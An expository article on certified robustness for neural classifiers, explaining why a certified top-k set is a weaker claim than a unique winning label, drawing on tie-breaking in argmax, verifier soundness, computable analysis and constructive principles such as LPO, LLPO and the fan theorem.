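# Certified top-k sets as a weaker claim than a unique winning label for neural classifiers

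## What does a classifier claim when it names one label?

A neural classifier is a trained function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Many classifiers that do well on ordinary inputs can be made to change their label by an alteration too slight for a viewer to notice. Researchers call inputs altered this way adversarial examples. Researchers who work on certified robustness try to prove that no alteration below a stated size can change the label, instead of testing the classifier against known attacks.

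Researchers who certify a classifier usually try to prove that one label scores above all the others at a given input and at every input near it. This may be impossible close to a tie, because the proof needs a definite positive gap between the scores. A certified top-k set gives a weaker guarantee, that the winner, or some named label, stays within a set of k labels. Researchers have stated this guarantee in several ways that are not equivalent. How much is lost by certifying the set instead of a single label depends on what the single label meant.

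### Scores, argmax and ties

A classifier with m labels computes m real numbers for each input, one per label, called scores or logits. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes them as the network's unnormalized outputs. They are not probabilities, since a score can be negative and the scores need not add up to one.

Suppose a classifier must label a satellite image as highway, river, pasture or forest. It scores highway 4.1, river 3.9, pasture 1.0 and forest 0.5. The user sees the label with the highest score, called the argmax, which here is highway. The margin is the amount by which one score exceeds another, so highway has a margin of 0.2 over river and 3.1 over pasture.

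Strictly speaking, the argmax is a set. If highway and river both scored 4.1, both would belong to it, and a program that has to print one label would need a rule for choosing. Most numerical libraries return the lowest index, which is that of the tied label listed first. NumPy and PyTorch's *torch.argmax* both follow this rule, and TensorFlow gives the example of an array of four zeros, for which the function returns index 0.

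The rule is a convention with exceptions. The documentation for an older TensorFlow interface does not guarantee which tied index is returned. In MindSpore, another machine-learning framework, the result on Ascend chips may not be the first occurrence. In a forum thread, *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of PyTorch 1.6.0 got index 3 from four zeros, and someone replied that they recalled version 1.7 fixing this. Asking for several labels does not remove the problem, because PyTorch's *torch.topk* may order tied elements differently from one call to the next.

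If a classifier breaks ties by choosing the label with the lowest index, the label it outputs scores higher than every label before it in the list and at least as high as every label after it. The label alone therefore doesn't show whether it had the highest score outright or tied with a later label and was chosen for its position.

### The perturbation ball and local robustness

A perturbation ball specifies which changes to an input count as small. The ball of radius ε around an input x is the set of all inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, in a stated norm. In the ℓ₂ norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. In the ℓ∞ norm, every coordinate may change at once, each by at most ε. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes the ℓ∞ norm as standard in certified training.

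Each image in CIFAR-10, a common test collection, has 32 by 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers. If brightness is rescaled from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1, then ε = 1/255 lets each number stay the same or move one step up or down. Counting only whole steps, the ball can hold 3 to the power 3,072 images, or about 10 to the power 1,465, which is too many to test a classifier on every one.

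*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) gives the usual definition, in which a classifier F is ε-locally robust at x if, for all x′, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies F(x) = F(x′). Because the definition covers every input within ε of x, a single one with a different label refutes the claim, and finding a million with the same label does not prove it.

This definition does not depend on the true label, so a classifier that labels a river as a highway at every point of the ball is locally robust but wrong. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses the same form of definition, with the classifier's own output as the reference. De Palma and Melis and colleagues require the correct label to win throughout the ball, so their condition combines accuracy with stability.

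Local robustness is also a claim about one input at a time. Leino and colleagues point out that only a degenerate classifier can be locally robust everywhere, because any other classifier has inputs arbitrarily close to a decision boundary, where the label changes.

### Three claims behind one label

When the screen shows "highway", a user might take it to mean any of the following, where sᵢ(x) is the score of label i at input x:

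- Highway has a highest score: s_highway(x) ≥ sᵢ(x) for every label i. A tie is compatible with this.
- Highway alone has the highest score: s_highway(x) > sᵢ(x) for every other label i.
- Highway alone has the highest score throughout the ball: s_highway(x′) > sᵢ(x′) for every other label i and every x′ within ε of x.

If highway is the sole winner throughout the ball, it is also the sole winner at the image, and so it has a highest score there. Neither implication holds in reverse. Running an argmax function once supports only the claim that highway has a highest score, possibly tied with other labels. The scores themselves also show whether highway won alone at that image, but a single run gives no information about the rest of the ball.

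Local robustness, as Leino and colleagues define it, requires a constant label but not a strict win, so it does not quite match any of the three. Suppose highway and river have exactly equal scores at every input in the ball, well above the other two labels, and highway comes first in the list. Software that breaks ties by choosing the lowest index reports highway everywhere in the ball, so the classifier is locally robust even though highway never wins alone. On a system with an unstable tie rule, the same network might not be locally robust.

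Melis and colleagues avoid the difficulty by writing robustness as a strict inequality, requiring each rival's score to be lower than the correct label's at every x′ in the ball. Tools that check such properties often work with the strict version too, but this is easy to miss because the user describes a counterexample for the tool to find. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the standard language for these queries, includes a sample query to check whether output Y0 can be less than or equal to output Y1. An exact tie counts as a counterexample under that condition, so a tool that proves there are no counterexamples has proved Y0 > Y1.

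### Certificates and the programs that find them

A certificate is finite data that lets someone check a claim about the whole ball without testing each input. A verifier, or certifier, is a program that tries to establish such a claim.

De Palma describes the common method, in which the verifier looks for the minimum, over the ball, of the winner's score minus each rival's score. If all these minima are positive, the label is the only winner everywhere in the ball. Finding the exact minima is an NP-complete problem, and exact algorithms can take time exponential in the size of the network. Faster verifiers compute a lower bound on each minimum instead. If all the bounds are positive, the proof succeeds. If a bound is negative, the true minimum may still be positive, so the result is inconclusive.

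Leino and colleagues use a certificate that a reader can check by hand once the bounds are known. For each label i, they compute a number Kᵢ that limits how fast its score can change as the input moves. Within a ball of radius ε around the input, the score of label i can therefore rise or fall by at most Kᵢε. In the worst case, the winner j loses Kⱼε while each rival i gains Kᵢε. If j would still be ahead of every rival, it remains the top label throughout the ball. Otherwise the network returns ⊥, an extra output meaning that no label is certified. It always returns ⊥ for an input exactly on a decision boundary.

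How far one can rely on a verifier depends on whether it is sound and whether it is complete. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, calls a proof method sound if every statement it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. A complete verifier settles every case, either by proving that the classifier is robust or by finding a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that abstains on every input never certifies a false claim.

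*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces developers' descriptions of the tools in an annual contest. The team behind PyRAT describes it as sound, and as complete for ReLU networks (a common type whose units replace negative numbers with zero), but only "given enough time". SobolBox samples inputs, refines the extreme values it finds and checks those against the property. When it reports that no violation exists, its developer calls that verdict "high-confidence but unsound".

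A method that is sound in theory can still have errors in its code. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports incorrect results for eight of the thirteen tools. The contest awarded 10 points for a correct answer, deducted 150 for an incorrect one and gave nothing for a timeout or an "unknown". α,β-CROWN, the winner, solved 3,164 instances and had one incorrect result. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results, and Agate, which its developer calls an early implementation, had 955. The incorrect results include missing counterexamples, so they are not all false proofs.

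The contest organizers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must produce an input that causes it, and the organizers run the network on that input. A tool that reports that the property holds has no equally simple evidence to offer. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs of such answers as a longer-term goal for the contest. Until tools supply them, a user who is told that the property holds is often trusting the program without a certificate in the strict sense.

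### When certification fails

Certification can fail even when no attack exists. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) separates these cases by using a verifier with three outputs, which returns 1 if it proves robustness, −1 if it finds an input in the ball with a different label, and 0 if it reaches no conclusion. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) uses only 1 and 0, with 1 for a certified point. Unless the procedure is complete, a 0 may mean either that the classifier is not robust at that point or that the procedure did not find a proof.

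*Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes the largest radius within which the correct label holds from the smaller radius that a verifier can certify. At any radius ε between the two, the classifier is robust but the verifier cannot prove it.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that, despite progress on complete verifiers, hard properties often remain infeasible to settle within a reasonable computing budget. The 2026 contest included sixty local-robustness questions about six image classifiers trained with certification in mind. To choose the questions, the proposers ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test properties per network. They deliberately drew eighteen of the sixty from the properties on which it timed out, having found neither a proof nor an attack.

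Suppose that within the ball around the satellite image, each score can change by at most 0.3 from its value at the image, so the difference between any two scores can change by at most 0.6. Highway leads river by only 0.2 at the image, so these bounds do not prove that highway wins throughout the ball. They also do not show that river overtakes it anywhere. A top-2 claim would be that highway and river have the two highest scores at every input in the ball.

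## Why must a strict inequality between scores come with a witness?

If highway scores 4.1 and river 3.9, a computer can confirm that highway is ahead with one comparison, because both scores are short decimals. In general, though, a score is a real number with infinitely many digits, and a program works with only finitely many of them at a time. If two scores are close, the digits computed so far may not show which is larger, and if the scores are equal, no number of digits will.

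A proof that one score exceeds another must therefore contain finite information that establishes the inequality. A positive rational number no larger than the difference between the scores is enough, and this number is called the witness. Researchers have studied the consequences of requiring witnesses, both in constructive mathematics, where a proof that something exists must supply a way of finding it, and in computable analysis, the study of what programs can do with real numbers.

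### Real numbers as approximations

*Computability and analysis* (Avigad and Brattka, 2012) traces the idea to Émile Borel, who around 1912 called a number computable if, for any n, one can obtain a rational number within 1/n of it. *Some Essential Constructive Foundations for Systems and Control* (Osinenko, 2026) uses a modern version, in which a real number x is an operation that takes any positive rational tolerance ε and returns a rational approximation. The approximations for tolerances ε and ε′ may differ by at most ε + ε′, since each lies within its own tolerance of the same number.

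Decimal tolerances are the easiest to read, so let xₙ be a rational number within 10⁻ⁿ of x. For the square root of 2, a program might produce 1, then 1.4, then 1.41. The size of the error has to be known, because otherwise a program could print 4 a million times and the limit could still be 5. Ziegler's *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* distinguishes sequences with known error bounds from those that merely converge.

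We say that x exceeds y if, at some stage n, xₙ − yₙ is greater than 2·10⁻ⁿ. Each approximation is off by at most 10⁻ⁿ, so x − y is at least xₙ − yₙ − 2·10⁻ⁿ, and this positive rational number is the witness. If x is larger than y, checking successive stages will always find such an n, at the latest when 4·10⁻ⁿ falls below x − y.

The inequality x ≤ y means that no stage produces a witness that x exceeds y. A witness at one stage proves x > y, whereas x ≤ y and x = y are claims about every stage. Osinenko defines x = y to mean that, for every ε, the approximations of x and y with tolerance ε differ by at most 2ε.

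### A search that may never stop

A program can look for a witness by going through the stages in order. For the satellite image it might produce the following lines.

| Stage | Error of each score, at most | Highway | River | Highway leads by at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 4.10 | 3.90 | 0.18 |

At stage 1 both scores could still be exactly 4.0, so the program goes on. At stage 2 it stops with the witness 0.18.

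Suppose instead that both scores are exactly 4. The last column might then read −2, −0.2, −0.02, −0.002 and so on, and the program never stops. Someone watching the output can't tell that it will never stop, because the first fifty lines could be the same if highway scored 4 + 10⁻⁵⁰ and river scored 4.

Strict inequality between real numbers is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that the program stops with yes if the claim is true and may run forever if it is false. Equality is not decidable, and Avigad and Brattka credit the proof to H. Gordon Rice. Borel had remarked earlier that one can detect a difference between two numbers by computing them precisely enough, but cannot in general know beforehand whether there is one.

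One proof uses the halting problem. For any program P, define a number r by approximations rₙ. Let rₙ be 0 if P has not stopped within n steps, and 10⁻ᵗ if P stopped at step t ≤ n. These approximations respect the permitted errors, and r equals 0 exactly when P never stops. A procedure that could always decide whether r = 0 could therefore decide whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists. Avigad and Brattka describe the same device for binary digits. If the approximations to a number begin 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, a program cannot safely print the first digit, because a later approximation may fall just above or just below 1/2.

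The result concerns a single procedure that must work for all pairs of real numbers. Equality may be decidable for a restricted class of numbers. For example, if every score is a whole multiple of 0.001, two different scores differ by at least 0.001, so approximations with an error of 0.0001 can tell a tie from a win. A ReLU network with rational weights and a rational input has rational scores, so exact arithmetic can detect a tie between them.

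Crook, Morgan and colleagues discuss a broader exception in *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*. If a network uses only piecewise-linear units such as ReLU, many questions about it can be written using only addition, multiplication and ≤. A general procedure can always answer questions of that form with a yes or a no, but it takes infeasibly long to run. Extending it to sigmoid units, which use the exponential function, seems to require Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory. The exception also fits poorly with measured data, because the procedure needs an exact description of the inputs and measurements are only approximate.

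### Two principles of omniscience

Constructive mathematicians measure how far a claim goes beyond what programs can do by comparing it with a few standard principles. One of them, the limited principle of omniscience (LPO), is that every infinite sequence of zeros and ones either consists entirely of 0s or contains a 1. This is trivial in ordinary logic, but in constructive mathematics asserting "A or B" requires being able to say which of the two holds.

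Diener (2018), in *Constructive Reverse Mathematics*, explains why constructive mathematicians do not accept LPO. L. E. J. Brouwer, the founder of intuitionism, used sequences built from unsolved problems. For example, for n ≥ 2, let the nth term be 0 if 2n is the sum of two primes and 1 otherwise. Anyone can calculate any given term, but asserting LPO for this sequence means claiming either a proof of Goldbach's conjecture or a counterexample. Such examples stop working once the problem is solved, as one based on Fermat's last theorem did when Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995. Later authors therefore argued about arbitrary sequences, and Errett Bishop gave the principle its name.

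According to *Theory of constructive semigroups with apartness* (2020), LPO is equivalent to decidable equality on the real numbers. Deciding equality here means proving either that two numbers are equal or that a positive gap separates them. LPO applies to the search for a gap when each stage is recorded as 0 if no gap has been found and 1 if one has. *Infinite Oracle Queries in Type-2 Machines (Extended Abstract)* (2009) gives the corresponding equivalence for machines that compute with infinite sequences.

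The lesser limited principle of omniscience (LLPO) is the principle that, in any binary sequence with at most one 1, either all the even-numbered terms are 0 or all the odd-numbered terms are 0. At least one of these must be true, since a single 1 cannot be in both places. But if every term checked so far is 0, nobody can tell which is safe to assert. *Commutative algebra* (2016) lists the equivalent statement that every real number is at most 0 or at least 0.

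LLPO is weaker than LPO. With LPO, one can find out whether a 1 occurs among the even-numbered terms and use the result to answer LLPO. LLPO does not give LPO, because when all the terms are 0, both of its answers are correct and neither shows that every term is 0. *Weihrauch Degrees, Omniscience Principles and Weak Computability* (2009) proves that LLPO is strictly weaker by ranking problems according to whether a program could turn a solution of one into a solution of another.

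*Effective Choice and Boundedness Principles in Computable Analysis* (2009) points out that a machine can solve both problems if it may revise its answer once. For LPO, it first prints "all zeros" and replaces this with "there is a 1" if a 1 appears. The final answer is always right, but a user who sees "all zeros" cannot tell whether a correction is still to come.

### The highest score without its label

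A program can compute the highest score even when scores tie. If xₙ and yₙ are within 10⁻ⁿ of x and y, then the larger of xₙ and yₙ is within 10⁻ⁿ of the larger of x and y. For more than two scores, the program takes the larger of the first two, then the larger of that result and the third, and so on. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018), a paper on a mathematical ideal of a rational agent, uses this method for any finite set of real numbers. When highway and river both score exactly 4, a program can print 4.000 to as many decimal places as the user likes without determining which label has the highest score.

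Naming a label that has the highest score is harder, and for two labels it is equivalent to LLPO. This argument follows from the definitions and is not taken from the literature on classifiers. Given a sequence with at most one 1, let r be 10⁻ᵏ if the 1 is in an even place k, −10⁻ᵏ if it is in an odd place k, and 0 if there is no 1. Suppose highway has the score 4 + r and river has the score 4. If a procedure names highway, then r is at least 0 and there is no 1 in an odd place; if it names river, then r is at most 0 and there is no 1 in an even place. Either answer therefore settles LLPO for that sequence.

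Conversely, applying LLPO to the difference between two scores would identify one that is at least as high as the other. With m labels, one would compare the label chosen each time with the next one, which takes m − 1 comparisons. *Weihrauch Complexity in Computable Analysis* (2017) treats choice among n options as a separate problem. This problem becomes harder as n grows, but enough two-option choices made in parallel can solve it.

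The weakest claim a user might read into the word "highway" is that highway has a highest score, possibly a shared one. No general procedure can guarantee even this near a tie. Deciding in every case whether highway wins alone would require LPO. Both difficulties disappear if the scores are known to differ. The paper on AIXI proves that a program can then compare two real numbers and find the argmax of a finite list with no repeated values.

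### Ruling out a tie

Suppose that assuming the labels highway and river have equal scores leads to a contradiction. In ordinary mathematics, it follows that one score is larger by some positive amount. In constructive mathematics, the proof shows only that the scores cannot be equal, and it may not contain a number that gives a margin between them.

Markov's principle would close part of this gap. As *Theory of constructive semigroups with apartness* states it, if it is impossible that every term of a sequence of zeros and ones is 0, then some term is 1. In the search for a witness, a term is 1 if the corresponding stage separates the two scores, and 0 otherwise. Since a tie is impossible, the terms cannot all be 0, so by Markov's principle some stage separates the scores. Bishop's school does not assume the principle, and the same work lists it with LPO and LLPO among the nonconstructive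 ones. The AIXI paper's result on unequal numbers also needs this kind of reasoning, to conclude that a program that cannot run for ever must stop.

Even with Markov's principle, the user knows only that the search will end. They have no advance limit on how long it will take and no margin until it finishes. Robustness depends on the size of the margin, which must be compared with the 0.6 by which the difference between two scores could change in the satellite example. Knowing only that the scores are unequal gives no number to compare, and robustness over a whole ball requires a margin that holds at every point.

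A stronger form of uniqueness does provide a margin. Suppose that for any two different labels we can prove, with a witness, that at least one scores below the maximum. We can then start with all m labels and repeatedly pick two, removing one that is proved to fall short. After m − 1 rounds, the one remaining label has the highest score, and the smallest gap between the maximum and a removed label's score is a margin over all the others.

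More generally, Diener observes that when an existence theorem needs a principle of this family, assuming that there is at most one solution often makes the theorem fully constructive. *Weihrauch Degrees, Omniscience Principles and Weak Computability* gives an exact counterpart for programs. If a problem can be solved with any number of parallel uses of LLPO, and each instance has only one correct answer, then an ordinary program can solve it. Finding an argmax that is promised to be unique is such a problem.

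### Cotransitivity

If b exceeds a, then for any real number x, a finite computation can always show that x exceeds a or that x is below b. Constructive mathematicians call this property cotransitivity and use it where ordinary mathematics would say that x is less than, equal to or greater than a given number.

For example, let d be highway's score minus river's, with a = 0 and b = 0.1. Suppose we compute d with an error of at most 0.04. If the approximation is 0.05 or more, then d is at least 0.01, so highway is ahead. If it is less than 0.05, then d is less than 0.09, so highway leads by less than 0.1 or not at all. The approximation and 0.05 are both rational numbers, which a computer can compare exactly, so the program always stops.

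The two answers overlap, so if d is 0.06, both are true and the program may give either, depending on which approximation it received. Without the overlap, the program might never stop. When b is only slightly larger than a, the overlap is narrow and the program has to compute more digits. Diener uses such tests to decide, for every n, that a number is below 1/2ⁿ or that it is above 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. He notes that the answers are easy to compute when the number is given as a sequence with a known error. If one assumes only that approximations of every precision exist, collecting the answers into one sequence requires an axiom of choice.

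### Why a computable classifier cannot jump

The same obstacle appears if we ignore the scores and look only at images and labels. Let each pixel's brightness be any real number from 0 to 1, and suppose that a program prints exactly one label for every image, with the label depending only on the image. The program stops after reading finitely many approximations to the brightness values. Any sufficiently close image is compatible with the same approximations, so the program must print the same label for it. Every image therefore has a neighbourhood in which the label does not change.

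Suppose a picture of a highway fades gradually into a picture of a river. If the label changes, there is a furthest point before which every image is labelled highway. If the image at that point is labelled highway, then so are the images just after it. If it has any other label, then the images just before it are not labelled highway either. Either case contradicts the choice of that point, so the label never changes and the classifier is constant.

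*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) proves this for networks whose inputs fill a box. The inputs that receive a given label form an open set, meaning that a small enough move from any of them stays inside the set. A box is connected, so it cannot be divided into two or more non-empty, non-overlapping open sets. *Computable decision making on the reals and other spaces* (Sherman, Chlipala and colleagues, 2018) points out that a continuous map from any connected space to a set of separate labels must be constant.

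More computing power does not help, because what the machine lacks is information about its input. Ziegler shows that functions computed from approximations with a known error stay continuous even if the machine can consult an oracle for the halting problem. Ziegler also considers the function that is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, which becomes computable if the program receives only lower approximations to the input and has to produce only lower approximations to the output. The program can then print 0 and raise it to 1 once the input proves to be positive, but an output of 0 is never final.

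Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) show in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* that a classifier is computable if and only if each of its classes is semi-decidable within the input space. In their example, the only inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, which form one class, and numbers between 2 and 3, which form the other, so a program need only check whether the input is above or below 1.5.

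Boche and colleagues also state that a classifier is not computable if two of its classes lie at distance zero from each other. This is too strong as worded. Suppose the inputs are all numbers between 0 and 2 except 1, with one label below 1 and another above. The classes come arbitrarily close, but for any permitted input, a good enough approximation shows which side of 1 it is on. The obstacle arises when the input space includes a point on the boundary. If ties are excluded, a program can answer for every other input, although the time it takes grows without limit as the inputs approach a tie.

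Stored images usually have a limited number of brightness levels, so there are finitely many of them and they do not form a connected space. Boche and colleagues show that the non-computability of classification does not arise in this quantized setting, but they also prove that converting real values to quantized ones is not computable. Rounding is discontinuous, so the problem already arises when a camera converts light into whole numbers, before the classifier runs.

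The argument does not apply to a program that is allowed to leave some inputs unanswered, base its answer on more than the input, or answer with several labels.

### Abstaining

Sherman and colleagues describe a yes-or-no decision as a pair of open sets, one where the program may answer yes and one where it may answer no. The program can answer everywhere only if the two sets together cover the whole space. To compare a number with zero, they use the positive numbers for yes and the negative numbers for no. Neither set contains zero, so the program gives no answer there.

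Crook and colleagues define a classifier as a continuous function that either outputs a label or diverges. They write divergence as ⊥, meaning no information, so a user waiting for a label cannot tell ⊥ from a label that is slow to arrive. Their example is a classifier that separates two classes with a flat surface and gives no answer for inputs exactly on it.

For neural networks, they suggest normalizing the scores to resemble probabilities and outputting a label only if its normalized score exceeds a threshold of at least 0.5. In the satellite example, the usual exponential normalization gives highway about 0.53 and river about 0.43, so a threshold of 0.5 yields highway and a threshold of 0.6 yields ⊥. The rule is cautious because it does not output a label with a normalized score of 0.4, even when every other label scores lower. A program that waits until one label has a witness against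 each of the other labels also fits the definition, and it fails to answer only when labels tie for the top score.

Crook and colleagues then ask what a program can find out about such a classifier in a whole ball. Their map locallyConstant takes an input x, a radius ε and a classifier, and has three possible answers:

- 1, if the classifier gives the same label to every input within ε of x;
- 0, if some input closer than ε gets a different label from x;
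- ⊥, if neither holds, for example because some inputs in the ball have no label but no two labels conflict.

They prove that this map is computable for Euclidean space, among others. One can picture the program running two searches side by side. The first collects neighbourhoods in which the program has confirmed the label, and returns 1 once they cover the ball. A closed ball in Euclidean space is compact, so if every input in it has this label, finitely many such neighbourhoods cover it and the search ends. The second search tries points from a list that comes arbitrarily close to every point of the ball, and returns 0 if it finds a different label. If the ball contains an exact tie but only one label around it, neither search ends. Crook and colleagues do not intend these procedures for implementation and make no claim about their speed.

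The ⊥ of Leino and colleagues' network is different, because the program prints it and stops. In exact arithmetic, this ⊥ is one more label, and the argument from connectedness applies to m + 1 labels as it does to m. Boche and colleagues make this point about an extra class for inputs that belong to none of the known ones. On a connected input space, a program cannot assign that class exactly where it belongs. A certifier that always stops must therefore be allowed to give either answer near the threshold, where one set of approximations may lead it to print a label and another to print ⊥. It remains sound as long as it prints a label only when it has a witness.

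Boche and colleagues reach a related limit by asking whether an algorithm, which they call an exit flag, could signal whenever another algorithm's answer is wrong. They prove that, on a connected input space, a flag can correctly identify at every input whether a computable approximation is within ε of its target function only if some program can approximate the target within ε everywhere. If the labels are the numbers 1 to C, an approximation with error below 1/2 determines the label exactly. A non-constant classifier on a connected space therefore has no such flag when ε is below 1/2.

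Partial detection is still possible. Boche and colleagues approximate the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, with the smooth curve (2/π) arctan(x). The error is below 0.1 when x is more than about 6.3 away from zero, and a program can confirm that an input lies in that region. A steeper curve, (2/π) arctan(1000x), reduces this distance to about 0.0063. No computable curve keeps the error below 1 on the whole line.

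Boche and colleagues conclude that algorithms cannot always detect their own errors. This applies to exact detection, which means flagging every wrong answer and no correct ones. An algorithm can still flag every error if it may also flag some correct answers, as a sound certifier does when it abstains.

### Accepting a near-winner

A program can also print a label every time if the label only has to score close to the maximum. For a chosen tolerance δ, the program computes each score with an error of at most δ/2 and prints the label with the largest approximation. That label's true score is at most δ/2 below its approximation, and no rival's true score is more than δ/2 above that same approximation. The printed label is therefore within δ of the highest score.

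Suppose highway and river both score 4 and δ is 0.1. The program may receive the approximations 4.02 and 3.98 on one run and print highway, then receive 3.99 and 4.01 on another and print river. Both answers are correct, because the claim is only that the printed label scores within 0.1 of the top score.

Sherman and colleagues call such a program nondeterministic because it can give different answers for the same input. Their program for comparing a number with zero may answer yes if the number is greater than −ε and no if it is less than ε. These two open sets cover the whole line, so there is always an answer, and they overlap between −ε and ε, where either answer is allowed. Cotransitivity is nondeterministic in the same way.

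The user no longer learns which label wins. If highway scores 4.00 and river 3.95, the program may print river. When the lead is larger than δ, only the true winner qualifies. The lead in the original satellite example is 0.2, so the program prints highway on every run.

### Returning a set

If the answer may contain several labels, the program need not choose between highway and river. Zhou and colleagues replace the classifier with a map from sets of inputs to sets of labels, where a smaller set of labels carries more information. They call the map robust if a small enough perturbation of the input does not remove information the map has already given.

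Their example is a classifier on the numbers from −1 to 1 that assigns c₁ to numbers up to and including 0 and c₂ to numbers above 0. Its tightest robust approximation gives {c₁} below 0, {c₂} above 0 and {c₁, c₂} at 0 itself. They prove that every classifier of the kind they consider has a tightest robust approximation, and that every robust approximation of a non-constant classifier returns more than one label for some input. The tightest one does so only on the boundaries between classes, which typically have no volume. It is not known in general whether a program can compute this approximation. In practice, people use a looser map, which may return several labels over a wider region.

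A program can produce such a set by starting with all the labels and deleting one whenever it finds a witness that another label scores higher. It never deletes a winner, so the set is correct at every stage and can only become more precise. In the satellite example, approximations with an error of 1 are enough to delete pasture and forest. The approximate scores are 4 for highway and river and 1 for pasture and forest, so highway leads both pasture and forest by at least 3 − 2 = 1.

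If highway and river are exactly tied, the program keeps both labels forever and can never confirm that the set is as small as possible. The user still has a correct answer from the first stage, but the size of the set depends on the scores. If pasture were also close to the top, the program might have to keep three labels, and requiring exactly two would cause the same difficulty in separating second place from third.

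## Why is a strict win at every point of the ball not enough?

Suppose highway scores higher than river at every input in the ball. Each input then has its own witness, a positive lower bound on highway's lead, which might be 0.1 at one input and 0.0001 at another. A certificate is finite, so it cannot list a witness for each of infinitely many inputs. It needs one positive lower bound that holds across the whole ball.

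Write d(x′) for highway's lead over river at the input x′. The two claims differ only in the order of their parts:

- Pointwise win: for every x′ in the ball, there is a μ > 0 with d(x′) ≥ μ.
- Uniform margin: there is a μ > 0 such that, for every x′ in the ball, d(x′) ≥ μ.

A uniform margin implies a win at every point, but the converse fails on some sets. For example, if the inputs are the numbers above 0 and up to 1, and highway's lead at x is x, then highway wins everywhere but its lead gets arbitrarily close to 0. This example doesn't apply to a perturbation ball, because the ball includes its edge. In ordinary mathematics, a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its lowest value at some point of the set. Highway wins at that point too, so its lowest lead is positive and is a uniform margin.

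Constructive mathematicians accept only part of this argument. The infimum of the lead is the largest number that the lead never falls below. Berger and Svindland (2016), in *Convexity and constructive infima*, recall that a program can compute it if the function is uniformly continuous, meaning that one can say in advance how close two inputs must be for their leads to differ by less than a given tolerance. The program computes the lead at each point of a grid that fine over the ball and takes the smallest value. It can do this for any tolerance, but it can't distinguish an infimum of 0 from a very small positive one until some approximation is precise enough to separate them. Bishop asked whether a strict win at every point guarantees that some approximation will eventually show the infimum to be positive.

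### Cutting the ball into pieces

A program might look for a uniform margin by dividing the ball. In the simplest case, the ball is the interval from 0 to 1, and the program computes a lower bound on highway's lead over the whole interval. If the bound is positive, it is a uniform margin. Otherwise, the program halves the interval and tries each half, and it keeps halving any piece whose bound is not positive. Each piece corresponds to a finite sequence of lefts and rights.

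If highway wins at a given input, the pieces around that input eventually become small enough for the lower bound to be positive. Every infinite sequence of halvings therefore reaches a finished piece. But the program stops only if all the pieces are finished by some single depth.

Brouwer's fan theorem guarantees such a depth. *Intuitionism* (2021) states the theorem as the claim that every bar has a finite subbar, where a bar is a set of finite sequences such that every infinite sequence begins with one of them. In ordinary mathematics, the same conclusion follows from König's lemma. Brouwer's proof, according to *Intuitionism*, "turns on a philosophical claim", and Bishop's school works without the theorem.

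Julian and Richman (1984), in *A Uniformly Continuous Function on [0,1]*, proved that the fan theorem, for trees of sequences in which a program can check membership, is equivalent to the claim in Bishop's question, that every positive, uniformly continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a positive infimum. They don't discuss classifiers, but their result applies when the function is the lead of one label over another.

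They also constructed a positive function whose infimum is 0, assuming that one can list all partial functions, which may return nothing for some inputs. This assumption holds if all functions are computable. For each m, if the mth function on the list returns left or right for every number from 1 to m, the resulting sequence of length m belongs to a set B. Any infinite sequence of lefts and rights is the mth function for some m, so its first m terms belong to B, which makes B a bar.

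However, B contains at most one sequence of each length. A sequence of length m is the beginning of 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ sequences of length n, so the members of B up to length n can stop at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ + … + 2 + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1 of the 2ⁿ sequences of length n. So at every depth, at least one piece is still unfinished.

To build a function, Julian and Richman first adjust the bar so that a program can check which sequences it stops. They then assign each unstopped sequence a point above the interval, placing the points for longer sequences lower, and let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearest of these points. Every x in the interval is a positive distance from these points, but the points come arbitrarily close to the interval, so the infimum of f is 0. Moving x changes f(x) by at most the distance moved.

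If f were highway's lead over river, highway would win at every input that a program could produce, but not by a uniform margin. In ordinary mathematics, the labels tie at an input that no program can compute. Assuming Markov's principle doesn't rule out such a function, because Oliver Aberth had already used that principle to construct one. The example is consistent with the search that Crook and colleagues use to confirm a label throughout a ball. Their argument that the search ends assumes that the label wins at every input, including the non-computable ones, and here it doesn't win at one of those.

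For a ReLU network with rational weights, unlike for f, a pointwise win on a box with rational corners does imply a uniform margin. The network's lead on the box consists of finitely many linear pieces, each on a region with rational corners, and its lowest value occurs at one of these corners. A verifier still has to find a positive lower bound on that value, and the network may have too many pieces to examine one by one.

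### Convex leads

Berger and Svindland showed that a pointwise win is enough for quasi-convex functions, even without the fan theorem. A function is quasi-convex if its value at any point between x and y is no greater than the larger of its values at x and y. They proved, within Bishop's mathematics, that such a function has a positive infimum if it is positive and uniformly continuous on a convex compact set of any finite dimension.

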